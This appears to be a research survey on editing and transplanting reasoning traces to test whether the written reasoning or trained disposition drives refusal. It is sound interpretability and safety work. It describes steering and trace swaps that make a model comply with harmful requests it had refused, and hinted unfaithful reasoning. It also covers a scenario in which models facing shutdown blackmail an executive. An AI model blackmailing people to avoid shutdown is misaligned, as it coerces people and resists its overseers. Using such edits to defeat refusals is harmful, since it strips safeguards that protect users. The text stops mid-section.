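# Editing, Inserting and Swapping Parts of a Model's Reasoning to Test What Drives Refusal and Compliance

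## Reasoning traces, and what an edit to one can test

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. The trace before a refusal often contains apparent grounds for it, such as a remark that the request is illegal, a mention of a policy, or a plan to decline politely. These lines may not be what causes the refusal. Researchers can test this by changing the lines and checking whether the model still refuses. Lanham and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 to test whether written reasoning determines a model's answers to ordinary questions. Applied to harmful requests, it can help show how much of a model's behavior follows from the words in its trace and how much from the trained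 model that processes them, which affects how far people can rely on traces for safety.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. In a reasoning model, the user's prompt comes first, then the reasoning trace between two special markers, then the answer (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). An ordinary chat model starts its reply straight after the prompt, and the first few words already commit it to refusing or helping, so whatever determines the outcome has to happen by then. In a reasoning model, the outcome could be determined when the model reads the prompt, at some point in the trace, or only at the transition from trace to answer.

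### Prefilling and the kinds of edit

A model receives its own earlier output as plain text, in the same form as the user's prompt, so an experimenter who runs the model can write part of that output for it. Prefilling a trace means writing its beginning. The experimenter gives the model the prompt, the marker that opens the trace and some chosen words, and the model continues from there.

Four kinds of edit recur in this literature. A replacement exchanges one passage for another, an insertion adds text, a deletion removes text, and a transplant moves text from one run, prompt or model into another. The run or model that supplies the text is the donor, and the one that continues from it is the receiver. The four kinds of edit can overlap. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used six edits, ranging from inserting one irrelevant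 step at a random point to deleting the last half of the trace. One of the six replaced the complete trace with one that another model had written on the same problem, which is both a replacement and a transplant. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) used the most extreme deletion, having a model answer with no trace.

Edits also differ in how well they fit the trace that precedes them. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the trace so far, and off-policy if it would not have. In their experiments, even a sentence the same model had written in a different run counted as off-policy, because it came from another context. To make on-policy edits, they had the model write candidate sentences from the exact point of the edit and kept those with the intended meaning.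 If a model carries on unchanged after a handwritten sentence, the reason may be that the sentence fits badly, and one with the same meaning in the model's own style might have changed its course. Transplants call for a similar check, the self-transplant, in which the model receives a passage from its own traces. Any change in refusal then shows what the act of transplanting does by itself.

After editing a trace, the experimenter can immediately add the end marker, which forces an answer, or leave the trace open and let the model reason until it closes the trace itself. Yamaguchi and colleagues did both. In one experiment, they kept complete traces and drew five answers from each. In another, they cut a trace after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut.

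Forcing an answer and leaving the trace open measure different things. A forced answer shows how the model responds to one fixed text, though a trace cut off mid-argument is itself somewhat off-policy, since the model would not have stopped there. In an open trace, the model can contradict the new passage, backtrack, or rewrite what the experimenter removed, so a deletion may not last. Macar and colleagues measure this rewriting with a "resilience" score, which counts how many times they had to intervene before the content of a deleted sentence stopped reappearing in the rest of the trace. Detection of the edit is a smaller concern, as Napa and colleagues found that current open models seldom notice such changes, whether they judge a finished trace or continue a partial one.

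### Content and disposition

Write p(M, x, r) for the probability that model M refuses prompt x given trace r. When r is a finished trace, this is the total probability that M gives to all the answers that amount to a refusal, once it has read x and r. When r is only the start of a trace, the model first writes some remainder s, and the probability becomes an average over the remainders it might write:

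p(M, x, r) = Σₛ P_M(s | x, r) · p(M, x, rs)

Here rs is the finished trace, and P_M(s | x, r) is the probability that M continues r with s. In the open-trace version, the model therefore both writes the rest of the trace and reads the whole trace.

The content effect is the change in refusal when the trace changes and the model and prompt stay the same, p(M, x, r′) − p(M, x, r). The disposition effect is the change in refusal when the model changes and the prompt and trace stay the same, p(M′, x, r) − p(M, x, r). Disposition here means a model's trained tendency to refuse or comply.

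Researchers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by sampling answers and counting. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew 15 continuations for each opening sentence they tested. If the true probability is one half, a share from 15 draws has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a reversal but not a mild shift. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most probable next token. Each trace then gives one answer, and they computed the compliance rate over their 100 test prompts. Greedy decoding is reproducible, but an edit that lowers the probability of refusal from 90% to 60% can leave the greedy answer unchanged.

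Once the prompt and the trace are fixed as text, the probabilities of the answer depend only on the weights of the model that reads them. That model computes its internal states afresh from the tokens, so a transplanted passage carries over none of the internal states of the model that wrote it. This assumes that the experimenter keeps the token boundaries and special markers intact and does not alter the receiving model's internals. Yang and colleagues rely on this property when they alter a model's internal activations while it writes traces, then return those traces to the same model with its activations unaltered.

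"The words" covers more than the reasons a trace states. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with a hint that favored a wrong answer. They picked 40 traces, one per question, in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentence of each trace, the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each point. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Because the new prompt lacked the hint, the hint could only have acted through the words of the trace. Yet no sentence mentioned it and most had only a small effect, so a person skimming for a decisive argument would probably have missed its influence. A content effect can therefore come from which facts the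 trace brings up and whether the model backtracks, as well as from any argument about whether to help.

When two models behave differently on the same prompt, they usually differ in both respects: each writes its own kind of trace and each reads traces in its own way. A transplant between them separates the two, though less cleanly than one might hope. Take invented refusal rates for a cautious model A and a permissive model B on one prompt:

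| | Trace written by A | Trace written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 90% | 80% |
| B answers | 50% | 10% |

With their own traces, model A refuses 90% of the time and model B 10%, a gap of 80 points. When A is given B's trace, its refusal rate falls by only 10 points, which attributes 10 points of the gap to the trace's content and the other 70 to disposition. When B is given A's trace, it refuses 50% of the time, which attributes 40 points to disposition and 40 to content. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because swapping the trace changes B's refusal rate more than A's. The share of the gap attributed to content therefore depends on which model is given the other's trace. An experiment on a single model measures the effect of the trace on that model and leaves its effect on the other unknown.

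### Two explanations of a refusal

Suppose a model receives a harmful request, writes a trace about the possible harm, and refuses. The considerations in the trace may have caused the refusal, and without them the model might have helped. Alternatively, the model's training may have ensured that it would refuse once it had read the prompt, and the trace only records that outcome.

The explanations make different predictions when the trace varies. If the trace drives the decision, p(M, x, r) should move with r, and a trace that leans toward helping should lead the model to help. If the trace only records the decision, p(M, x, r) should stay high whatever r contains. Given a planted compliant trace, the model would then decline if forced to answer immediately, and would return to declining if allowed to continue the trace.

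Yamaguchi and colleagues base the test on variance. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer drawn from the first scores 0 for compliance and every answer drawn from the second scores 1. The standard deviation of the scores is 0 within each trace and 0.5 across both. This gap means the outcome depends on which trace the model wrote. They note that the absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because a model could decide during the trace and still reach the same result every time. Its answers would then vary as little as those of a model that had decided from the prompt alone. Repeated sampling cannot tell these two cases apart, but an edit can help, because it supplies a trace that the model would rarely or never write for that prompt.

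A large content effect does not prove the first explanation either. It shows that this model will follow a changed text, but not that the original text persuaded it, because the prompt alone may have made a refusing trace nearly certain. In that case, changing the trace would still change the answer, but the main cause of the refusal would be the training that made the trace so predictable. An edit skips the step in which the model chooses what to write, and disposition acts partly through that choice.

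The same logic applies to the length of reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work in which more computation at answer time made models harder to attack, and other work in which reasoning opened new weaknesses. Comparisons of short and long reasoning are hard to interpret because longer traces also differ in content. A model with more room may recall a rule against the request, or it may work out the details of how to fulfill it. If refusal rises with length, either the extra tokens or their content could be responsible.

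An edit can change the content of a trace while keeping its length nearly the same. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, on a request about identity theft, two opening sentences of 17 and 16 words had opposite results in a small open model. The first presented the topic as something the writer was trying to work out, and the continuations scored 0.98 for compliance on average. The second observed that someone was asking about the topic, and all 15 continuations scored 0. Neither sentence contains an argument. The model wrote the rest of each trace itself, so the total lengths may have differed by more than the one word the experimenters introduced.

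### How researchers score a refusal

Every result in this field depends on a person or a program judging whether an answer is a refusal. The simplest method searches the answer for stock apologies. Yang and colleagues checked it against 50 answers to harmful instructions that they had labeled by hand. Phrase matching recognized every compliant answer but only 36% of the refusals, and it was right on 68% of the answers overall. A classifier from the Llama Guard family of safety-screening models recognized 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant answers, and it was right on 86% overall.

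Those percentages fit together only if the 50 answers split evenly into 25 refusals and 25 compliant answers. In that case, phrase matching missed 16 refusals and would have reported a compliance rate of 82%, compared with 50% from the hand labels. The classifier would have reported 52%, but only because its seven errors nearly cancel out. Fifty answers is a small sample, but the gap between the methods is far too wide to be due to chance.

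Such errors can bias an editing experiment because they may be more common on one side of the comparison. An edit may change the style of a refusal, say from a stock apology to a paragraph of explanation, without changing the decision to refuse. Phrase matching would count that as a drop in refusals, and the experimenter would wrongly report that the edit's content had affected the decision.

Some answers are hard to label as either refusal or compliance. Yang and colleagues give an example of compliance in which the model answers a request for malware by listing a few approaches in general terms, calling them illegal and finally recommending that the reader study defense. StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own grader, scores each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, specific compliance), based on whether the model refused and on how specific and convincing the answer is. However,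 an average score of 0.5 can mean that half the answers complied in full or that all of them complied partially.

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the StrongREJECT grader the prompt and the final answer, but not the trace. This makes sense for measuring what the user receives, but the refusal rate then leaves out anything the trace reveals. In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, the model's trace describes ways to break into an official's email account, and the model then declines in its final answer. A grader that sees only final answers correctly counts this as a refusal, even though anyone who can read the trace has seen the material.

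### Which models researchers can edit

Editing a reasoning trace requires control over the exact text that the model reads, including the markers around the trace. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has that control. When customers can reach a commercial model only through a programming interface (API), the provider decides what they may send and see. Yang and colleagues left out proprietary models because their providers do not release the reasoning in unaltered form. Napa and colleagues reported in 2026 that the APIs of proprietary frontier models do not support prefilling the chain of thought.

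Providers have since further limited the text that developers can insert. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the API reference for Claude models, still describes prefilling, in which the developer ends a request with the start of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Models that don't support it return an error. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog from April, support stops at version 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the newest models return the error. The API reference allows one exception. After a refusal, a developer can pass the model's partial output to a fallback model, which may continue it, but the text must be what the first model wrote.

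The trace itself is harder to edit. Claude's reasoning reaches the developer as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the developer sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on whether the conversation before such a block has changed since the model wrote it. If it has, the request fails, unless the developer agrees to have the block removed. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four slightly older models. Anthropic says the check is meant to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on a stronger model's outputs, because users could alter the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The check also stops safety researchers who want to edit a trace, though they are not its target.

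OpenAI keeps its reasoning hidden as well. Its API returns encrypted items that only models of the same family can reuse, so a trace can't be transplanted from an older family to a newer one, even unread. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full trace of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, and notes that the hosted models will not offer this for now. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is an exception among commercial providers because its API returns the trace as readable text alongside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. DeepSeek has also offered a beta feature in which the user supplies the start of the model's message, and a software package on pkg.go.dev (2026) still listed it in September as a protocol separate from ordinary chat.

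An outsider can still put text that imitates reasoning into the prompt of a closed model. This is a different experiment from editing r, because it changes x and the model generates r itself.

The evidence on edited traces therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, often small ones, whose safety training varies widely. Two of the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its outputs, and their documentation records no safety training of their own. A third, Qwen3-8B, also learned its reasoning by distillation from a larger model. Only GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies in its trace. If the two DeepSeek models follow whatever their trace contains, this may be partly because nobody trained them to do otherwise.

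## Fixing a whole trace and swapping it within one model

The variance test that Yamaguchi and colleagues ran on four open models can show, without any editing, that a refusal depends on the trace. But it covers only the traces a model writes on its own, and on many harmful requests all of those end in refusal. Yang and colleagues therefore supplied complying traces to see how a model responds to them on such requests.

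### Many traces for one prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues used 2,446 prompts. Of these, 1,946 came from five public benchmarks and included both clearly harmful and borderline requests. They added the other 500, all borderline, because some models, GPT-OSS-20B in particular, refused so much of the main set. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and gave five answers from each finished trace, for up to 25 answers per prompt. The StrongREJECT grader scored every answer.

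They compared two standard deviations. The first covers all the scores for a prompt, whichever trace they came from. The second covers only the scores from a single trace, averaged over the prompt's traces. The more the outcome depends on the trace, the further the second falls below the first. Averaged over all prompts, the results were:

| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation, answers from one trace |
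|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

GPT-OSS-20B's answer is almost certain once the trace is fixed. Its first figure is also low because the model refuses most of the prompts every time.

The drop in the other three models is harder to interpret, because a standard deviation computed from five scores tends to be smaller than one computed from 25, even if the trace makes no difference. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 24 times and complies once by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 scores is about 0.20. Within traces, it is 0.40 for the trace with the stray answer and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. The within-trace average is then 41% of the overall standard deviation, although one stray answer isn't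 evidence that the trace has any influence. For the two DeepSeek models and Qwen3-8B, the ratio is between 51% and 62%, so these averages alone are weak evidence of the trace's influence. For GPT-OSS-20B it is 7%, which stray answers can't explain.

Individual prompts give better evidence for the distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose answer scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within traces. They found at least 32 such prompts for each of the two models they followed up, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek model generated five traces, and the researchers drew ten answers from each. All the answers from three traces scored 0, and all those from the other two scored 1. If the fifty answers were independent coin tosses, they would almost never split by trace like this.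 The comparable prompts for GPT-OSS-20B were milder, such as a request for a social media post against surrogacy.

To save money and time, the researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B locally as the grader in place of the usual GPT-4o-mini, so the model scored its own answers. On 200 sampled answers, the two graders' scores differed only slightly. A biased grader could shift the mean scores in the table, but it probably wouldn't make the scores of answers from the same trace match, since it isn't shown the trace.

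The experiment supports a causal conclusion because the model samples its traces at random from the same prompt, so only the text of the trace differs between one group of five answers and the next. But the answers in a group share the whole trace, so the experiment can't show which words mattered. A trace often ends with a plan to decline or to help, and the answer may just carry out that plan. Fixing the trace would then fix the answer, but something much earlier in the trace may have led the model to write the plan. When the researchers cut traces after each sentence and let the model continue, most of the variation in the DeepSeek model disappeared within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B it shrank more gradually.

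### A complying trace in a model that refuses

Yang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, all of which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused. To get traces that complied, they had the model write new ones while steering it, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The vector pushed the activations away from their average on refused harmful requests and toward their average on harmless ones. The researchers then turned steering off, replaced each original trace with the new one, and had the model write only the final answer.

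They also ran the reverse combination, in which the steered model answered after its original, refusing trace. Together with the unaltered model and the fully steered one, this gives four compliance rates:

| | Original trace | Trace written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering during the answer | 0% | 48% |
| Steering during the answer | 39% | 94% |

The 48% comes from the content of the inserted traces, not from the act of inserting them. Because the researchers used greedy decoding, giving the model back its own trace would reproduce its original refusal, so the 0% cell also serves as a self-transplant control. But the model still refused the other 52 requests when given traces written under steering, although the steered model complied with nearly all the requests when it used those traces.

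If steering stands in for a change of disposition, the table can also be used to divide the 94-point gap between content and disposition. Changing the trace raises compliance by 48 points without steering and 55 points with it. Changing the activations raises compliance by 39 points with the original trace and 46 points with the new one. Content therefore accounts for 51% to 59% of the gap, depending on which change is made first. The order matters much less here than it can when one model follows a swapped trace far more readily than the other.

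The difference between the two orders is the interaction, 94 − 39 − 48 + 0 = 7 points. With 100 requests per cell, the standard errors are about 5 points for the 39% and the 48%, and about 2 for the 94%. If the cells were independent samples, the interaction would have a standard error of 7.4 points, slightly more than the interaction. But all four cells use the same requests, so the correct standard error could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 points, depending on which requests the model complied with in each cell, which the published totals don't show. Classifier errors in labeling the answers could also obscure a difference this small.

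Some requests needed both steering and the new trace. The small interaction doesn't mean that the two work separately, because their effects add up neatly only in the totals. The model complied with 39 requests under steering alone and 48 with the new trace alone. Those are at most 87 different requests, so at least 7 of the 94 it complied with under both changes needed both. That minimum assumes that the 39 and the 48 don't overlap, which is unlikely, because some requests are probably easier to unlock by any method. If all 39 were among the 48, at least 46 requests needed both changes.

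The cells may also not be comparable because steering may have been applied at different layers. A steering vector acts at one layer, and its effect varies greatly with the layer. Yang and colleagues tried many layers in each steered condition. The 39% is the highest rate in one such sweep, and the 94% comes from another. They do not state which layer produced the traces for the 48% cell, so it is unclear whether all the cells share a layer. If the 48% and 94% cells share one, steering alone at that layer gave at most 39%, and the interaction there is at least 7 points. Otherwise, the table combines different interventions and the interaction has no clear meaning.

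The researchers also steered the model with the trace removed entirely. With steering on throughout, the model complied with 39% of requests after its original refusing trace, 70% with no trace, and 94% after a trace written under steering. The 31-point difference between the first two is several times its standard error. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original trace actively reinforces refusal. This is plausible, but they did not test the unsteered model without a trace. A model trained to reason before every answer may refuse less when it has to answer immediately, whatever its trace would have contained. Without that baseline, the 31 points could partly reflect the missing reasoning step.

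The experiment also doesn't show which words in the traces changed the model's behavior. On inspection, the original traces stressed ethical reasons and the steered ones left them out, but the researchers did not check every trace for this or test whether deleting the ethical passages raised compliance. The steered traces may instead have worked because a complying trace tends to plan the answer. In the printed example, the trace outlines a requested defamatory article part by part. A model that reads such a plan might follow it even if the trace also contained an objection. The results come from a single model. It had a mean compliance score of 0.621 on the broader prompts of Yamaguchi and colleagues, so the 100 requests it always refused are probably among those it refuses most firmly.

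### Moving a trace away from the hint that shaped it

Steering influenced the trace but was absent when the model answered, so any remaining effect had to come through the text. In their experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, Macar and colleagues used the same logic with a misleading hint and ordinary multiple-choice questions, moving growing portions of a trace into a prompt without the hint. Moving the trace a sentence at a time let them see where its influence came in, which a single swap of the whole trace can't show.

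Macar and colleagues had the model answer each question 100 times with a hint, in which a professor favored a wrong option, and 100 times without it. They kept the 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers choosing that option by at least 10 percentage points, then picked the traces by hand. The results therefore describe cases in which the hint worked. They cite earlier work in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer.

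An earlier post on the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a model that gives the hinted answer 10% of the time but might give it 30% of the time after the first 8 of 30 sentences from a hinted trace. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a re-analysis on the personal website intentionallydense, reports rates for 28 distinct questions from the published data. The model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time with none of the trace and 99% of the time with all of it. The re-analysis also found repeated questions, with only 38 different questions in a set of 47 entries. This makes the sample smaller than it looks, though it would not reverse the result.

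The 99% is the least informative number. The researchers picked these traces because they reached the hinted answer, and a model that reads a complete argument for an option will naturally choose it, just as fixing a trace fixed the answers in the variance experiment. The middle of the curve is more informative because the model is already more likely to end on the hinted answer there, even though the trace has not reached its conclusion and the model could still reason toward a different answer.

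The hint seems to have worked partly by reducing self-correction. Across all traces, the word "Wait", which often begins a reversal, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that hints affect error correction, but does not show that this explains their whole effect. A simple classifier trained to tell hinted traces from unhinted ones by word frequency was right 65–75% of the time, so vocabulary alone does not reliably identify a hinted trace.

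These questions involve no harmful requests, so they can't show how gradually refusal changes. The sharp effect of opening sentences in the distilled DeepSeek models suggests that the change is sometimes abrupt. The same method would apply directly to refusal, though. An experimenter could take a trace that a model wrote under some permissive influence, such as steering, and move it sentence by sentence into the bare request. A steady rise in compliance would mean that the influence was spread over many small choices, while a jump would point to a particular sentence, which the experimenter could then edit on its own.

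Both transplants keep the start of the donor trace. None of these experiments replaces only the middle of a refusing trace with the middle of a complying one. Such a swap would separate the effect of the middle from the effects of the opening and the stated conclusion, but it would be awkward to run. If the experimenter keeps the old ending, the answer will probably follow it, whatever the new middle contains. If the experimenter removes the old ending, the model writes its own and may return to refusing, so the experiment tests both how the model processes the new middle and how it continues from it.

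### Controls for mere disruption

A transplant removes the model's original trace and adds a new one, and either change could affect the answer. In the steering experiment, removing the original trace raised compliance from 39% to 70%, even though no complying text replaced it. Some of the 48% compliance in the unsteered model could therefore come from losing the refusing trace rather than from the content of the new one. Running the unsteered model with no trace, which was not tested, would show how much.

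As a control for the hint experiment, intentionallydense took traces that had reached the correct answer without a hint and inserted them into two smaller models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, these traces raised the share of correct answers from 33% to 91%, while hinted traces had raised the share of hinted answers from 30% to 93%. The answers moved toward whichever option the trace supported, whereas both kinds of trace should have pushed them the same way if a long inserted passage merely confused the model or used up its room to think. The work has not been peer reviewed, but the control is simple and the difference is large.

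Shuffled text is a more direct control. The experimenter scrambles the donor's words and inserts them in the same place, which keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the argument. Liao and Li (2026) used this control on three diffusion language models in *The Answer Is Not the State*. Such a model starts from a response of only blanks and fills them in over repeated passes, in no fixed order. An experimenter can therefore blank out the answer near the end and have the model regenerate it while the reasoning stays in place.

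The task was 150 multiple-choice questions, each with a passage of evidence in view. In half of the runs the evidence was correct. In the other half, the researchers had replaced the right answer in the evidence with a wrong one. Late in each run they blanked out the answer, changed the reasoning, and let the model rebuild its answer with the evidence unchanged. Pooled over the three models, the share of correct answers was:

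| Reasoning in place when the model rebuilt its answer | With correct evidence | With corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| From a run with the opposite evidence | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| The same opposite reasoning, words shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| None, so the model wrote it afresh | 96.9% | 9.1% |

Coherent reasoning from the opposite run moved the answers toward that run's conclusion, by 16 points in the first column and 19 in the second. Shuffled reasoning moved them away from that conclusion and toward whatever the evidence in view supported. Compared with the model's own reasoning, it made the model more accurate when the evidence was correct and less accurate when the evidence was corrupted. Averaged over the two columns, the coherent text moved the answers 28.3 points further toward the opposite run's conclusion than the shuffled text did.

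The size of the estimate therefore depends on the comparison. The transplant moved answers by 17.8 points on average compared with the model's own reasoning, and by 28.3 compared with shuffled text. The larger figure is not a cleaner estimate of the same effect, because the model relies less on scrambled reasoning and more on the evidence. Liao and Li also acknowledge that shuffling makes the text less fluent, so the control can't separate the effect of a passage's meaning from the effect of its fluency. Ordinary reasoning about an unrelated question would be a useful additional control, since it is fluent but supports neither answer.

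The steering experiment has no result of this kind, because none of its six conditions uses a shuffled or irrelevant trace. The diffusion results don't predict what such a control would find, because those models read the whole response at once and their task had four answer options and no harmful requests. If a refusing model behaved like the diffusion models, it would fall back on the request and its training when given a scrambled complying trace, and it would keep refusing. The 48% would then be due to the organized content of the steered traces. If scrambled traces produced nearly as much compliance as intact ones, the model would be refusing less because the transplant had removed or garbled its usual reasoning, and the content of the new trace would matter little.

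## Replacing or inserting sentences partway through

Replacing a whole trace can show that its text matters, but not which part. Editing one sentence and keeping everything before it helps locate that part, but the model may undo the edit as it writes the rest of the trace. Researchers disagree about which edits last. One study found that a new sentence has much effect only if the model could have written it at that point. In another, the best results came from inserting prewritten text at random places in the trace.

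### Inserting doubts into a plan to blackmail

Macar and colleagues used a scenario that Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had built to see whether models would resort to blackmail. The model plays an email assistant at a consulting firm and learns from the inbox that the firm will wipe it at 5 p.m. that day, that one executive could stop this, and that he is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to expose him. Macar and colleagues also looked at whistleblowing, where the model reports his conduct to others. Nobody asks the model for anything harmful, so the experiment tests whether it drops a harmful plan of its own, and the results may not carry over to refusing a user's request.

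The researchers inserted sentences with one of six meanings, each of which might deter the model: an alternative option, the consequences of the action, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause to think, or a question about the current approach. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took the rest from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in other runs. For the on-policy version, they chose among the model's own candidate sentences by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning.

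Off-policy sentences from all three sources mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger effects that were more consistent in direction, and for some target meanings they cut the rate by as much as 100%. The typical difference between the methods is smaller than this suggests, because 100% was the largest reduction.

The choice of positions could have favored the on-policy method. The researchers edited each trace at its five most important sentences, and they had measured importance by having the model rewrite the trace from each sentence onward, so resampling was already known to change the outcome at these positions. They found a similar pattern at random positions, which mostly answers this concern. They also tried an agent that could see the model's token probabilities while writing its sentences. Its insertions still had less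 effect than resampled ones, so choosing likely words was not enough to match resampling.

In conference slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues explain the gap by error correction. The model treats a foreign sentence as irrelevant or as not its own, and then ignores or overwrites it. They had looked for signs of this in the 128 characters on either side of each insertion, which is about 20 words each way. They sorted each case by whether the model carried on as before, acknowledged the sentence but kept its course, or shifted its plan:

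| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: plan shift | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled on the spot | 67.4% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Same model, other run | 62.0% | 10.3% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 3.8% | 25.7% |
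| Written by hand | 64.7% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% |

The model ignored off-policy sentences more often than resampled ones, as the explanation predicts. But in the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences shifted the plan nearly as often as resampled ones (62–65% of the time, compared with 67%). The off-policy sentences still left the blackmail rate almost unchanged, so being ignored can't be the main reason they failed.

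The examples that Macar and colleagues print suggest another reason, that a plan shift need not be a shift away from harm. In one, the model is thinking about the executive's passcode when a sentence the researchers wrote questions the approach, and the model turns to using his affair against him. In another, a question about how best to proceed, taken from the same model's other runs, moves the reasoning from his personal life to a technical way of stopping the wipe. A 20-word window also can't show whether a better plan lasted. And the table has no row for unedited traces, which probably change direction fairly often on their own.

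On-policy sentences must work better because of their words, since the text is the model's only input. Sentences from the same model's other runs are the most useful comparison. They share the model's style but had little effect, probably because they don't connect to the passage before them. A resampled doubt can dismiss the specific idea the model has just raised, whereas a doubt from another run is usually a general remark that could refer to anything. If this explanation is right, on-policy sentences may owe part of their effect to being more specific, and a careful experimenter could write equally specific ones by hand.

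Results on mathematics problems fit this reading. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones, and they shifted the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). The average local effect, on a scale from 0 to 5, was still larger for resampled sentences (3.84 against 3.49). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. For example, a reminder to check the last step makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation.

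### Ideas that come back after a deletion

Insertion leaves the model's own reasons in place, so testing whether a stated reason matters requires removing it and keeping it from returning. Macar and colleagues' resilience score measures how hard this is. They cut the trace at the target sentence, have the model write a new continuation, and find the sentence closest in meaning to the one they removed. If the similarity is above a threshold, they cut again at that sentence and repeat. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

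The procedure also yields continuations in which the idea never reappears, and these allow a cleaner test of its influence. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes when the sentence is present and P the distribution when its content is absent from the rest of the trace. The outcomes are six categories that run from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown, as judged by another language model. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

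D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

This is 0 when removing the idea changes nothing, and it grows as the outcomes diverge.

The researchers applied both measures to four open-weight reasoning models, using 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and 100 continuations per sentence. They labeled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan, or expressing self-preservation. When they replaced a sentence only once and allowed the idea to reappear later, all the categories looked about equally important. When they counted only the continuations from which the idea had disappeared, planning sentences stood out as influential, while self-preservation statements had almost no influence, with divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were initially 50% likely, such divergences would correspond to shifts of roughly 2 to 4 percentage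 points. Self-preservation statements also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds of replacement.

Inserting statements of self-preservation gave the same result. Neither the on-policy nor the off-policy versions changed the blackmail rate much. Because this was true even of the on-policy versions, the null result isn't just another case of a badly fitting sentence.

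Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about wanting to survive work more as rationalizations than as causes, though they call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves. Deleting the sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the model still reads them before every token it writes. The threat could therefore be driving the blackmail even if the model never writes that it wants to survive. Testing that would require changing the prompt as well.

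The same measurement could be applied to traces in which the model refuses. A statement that a request is unethical might be as dispensable as a statement about survival, or as resilient and influential as the planning sentences were. Measuring how often such objections return after deletion, and what happens when they don't, would help show whether their absence from Yang and colleagues' steered traces mattered.

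### Prewritten text at random places

Other researchers later asked a more practical question, which was how best to redirect a model that is already reasoning. Their write-up has not gone through peer review. They compared three methods, and each could be applied to a trace several times:

- Targeted substitution. A program searches the trace for listed phrases as the model writes it. When one appears, the program cuts the trace there, puts in a prewritten phrase that points the other way, and lets the model continue.
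- Random insertion. The program adds the same prewritten text without searching for anything. At each word there is a fixed probability of an insertion, 0.0067 in the main experiments, which works out to one every 150 words or so.
- Rejection sampling. The program finds a listed phrase, goes back to just before it, and has the model write the passage again, up to ten times, until the phrase no longer appears.

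Only rejection sampling is on-policy, since the model writes every word of the result.

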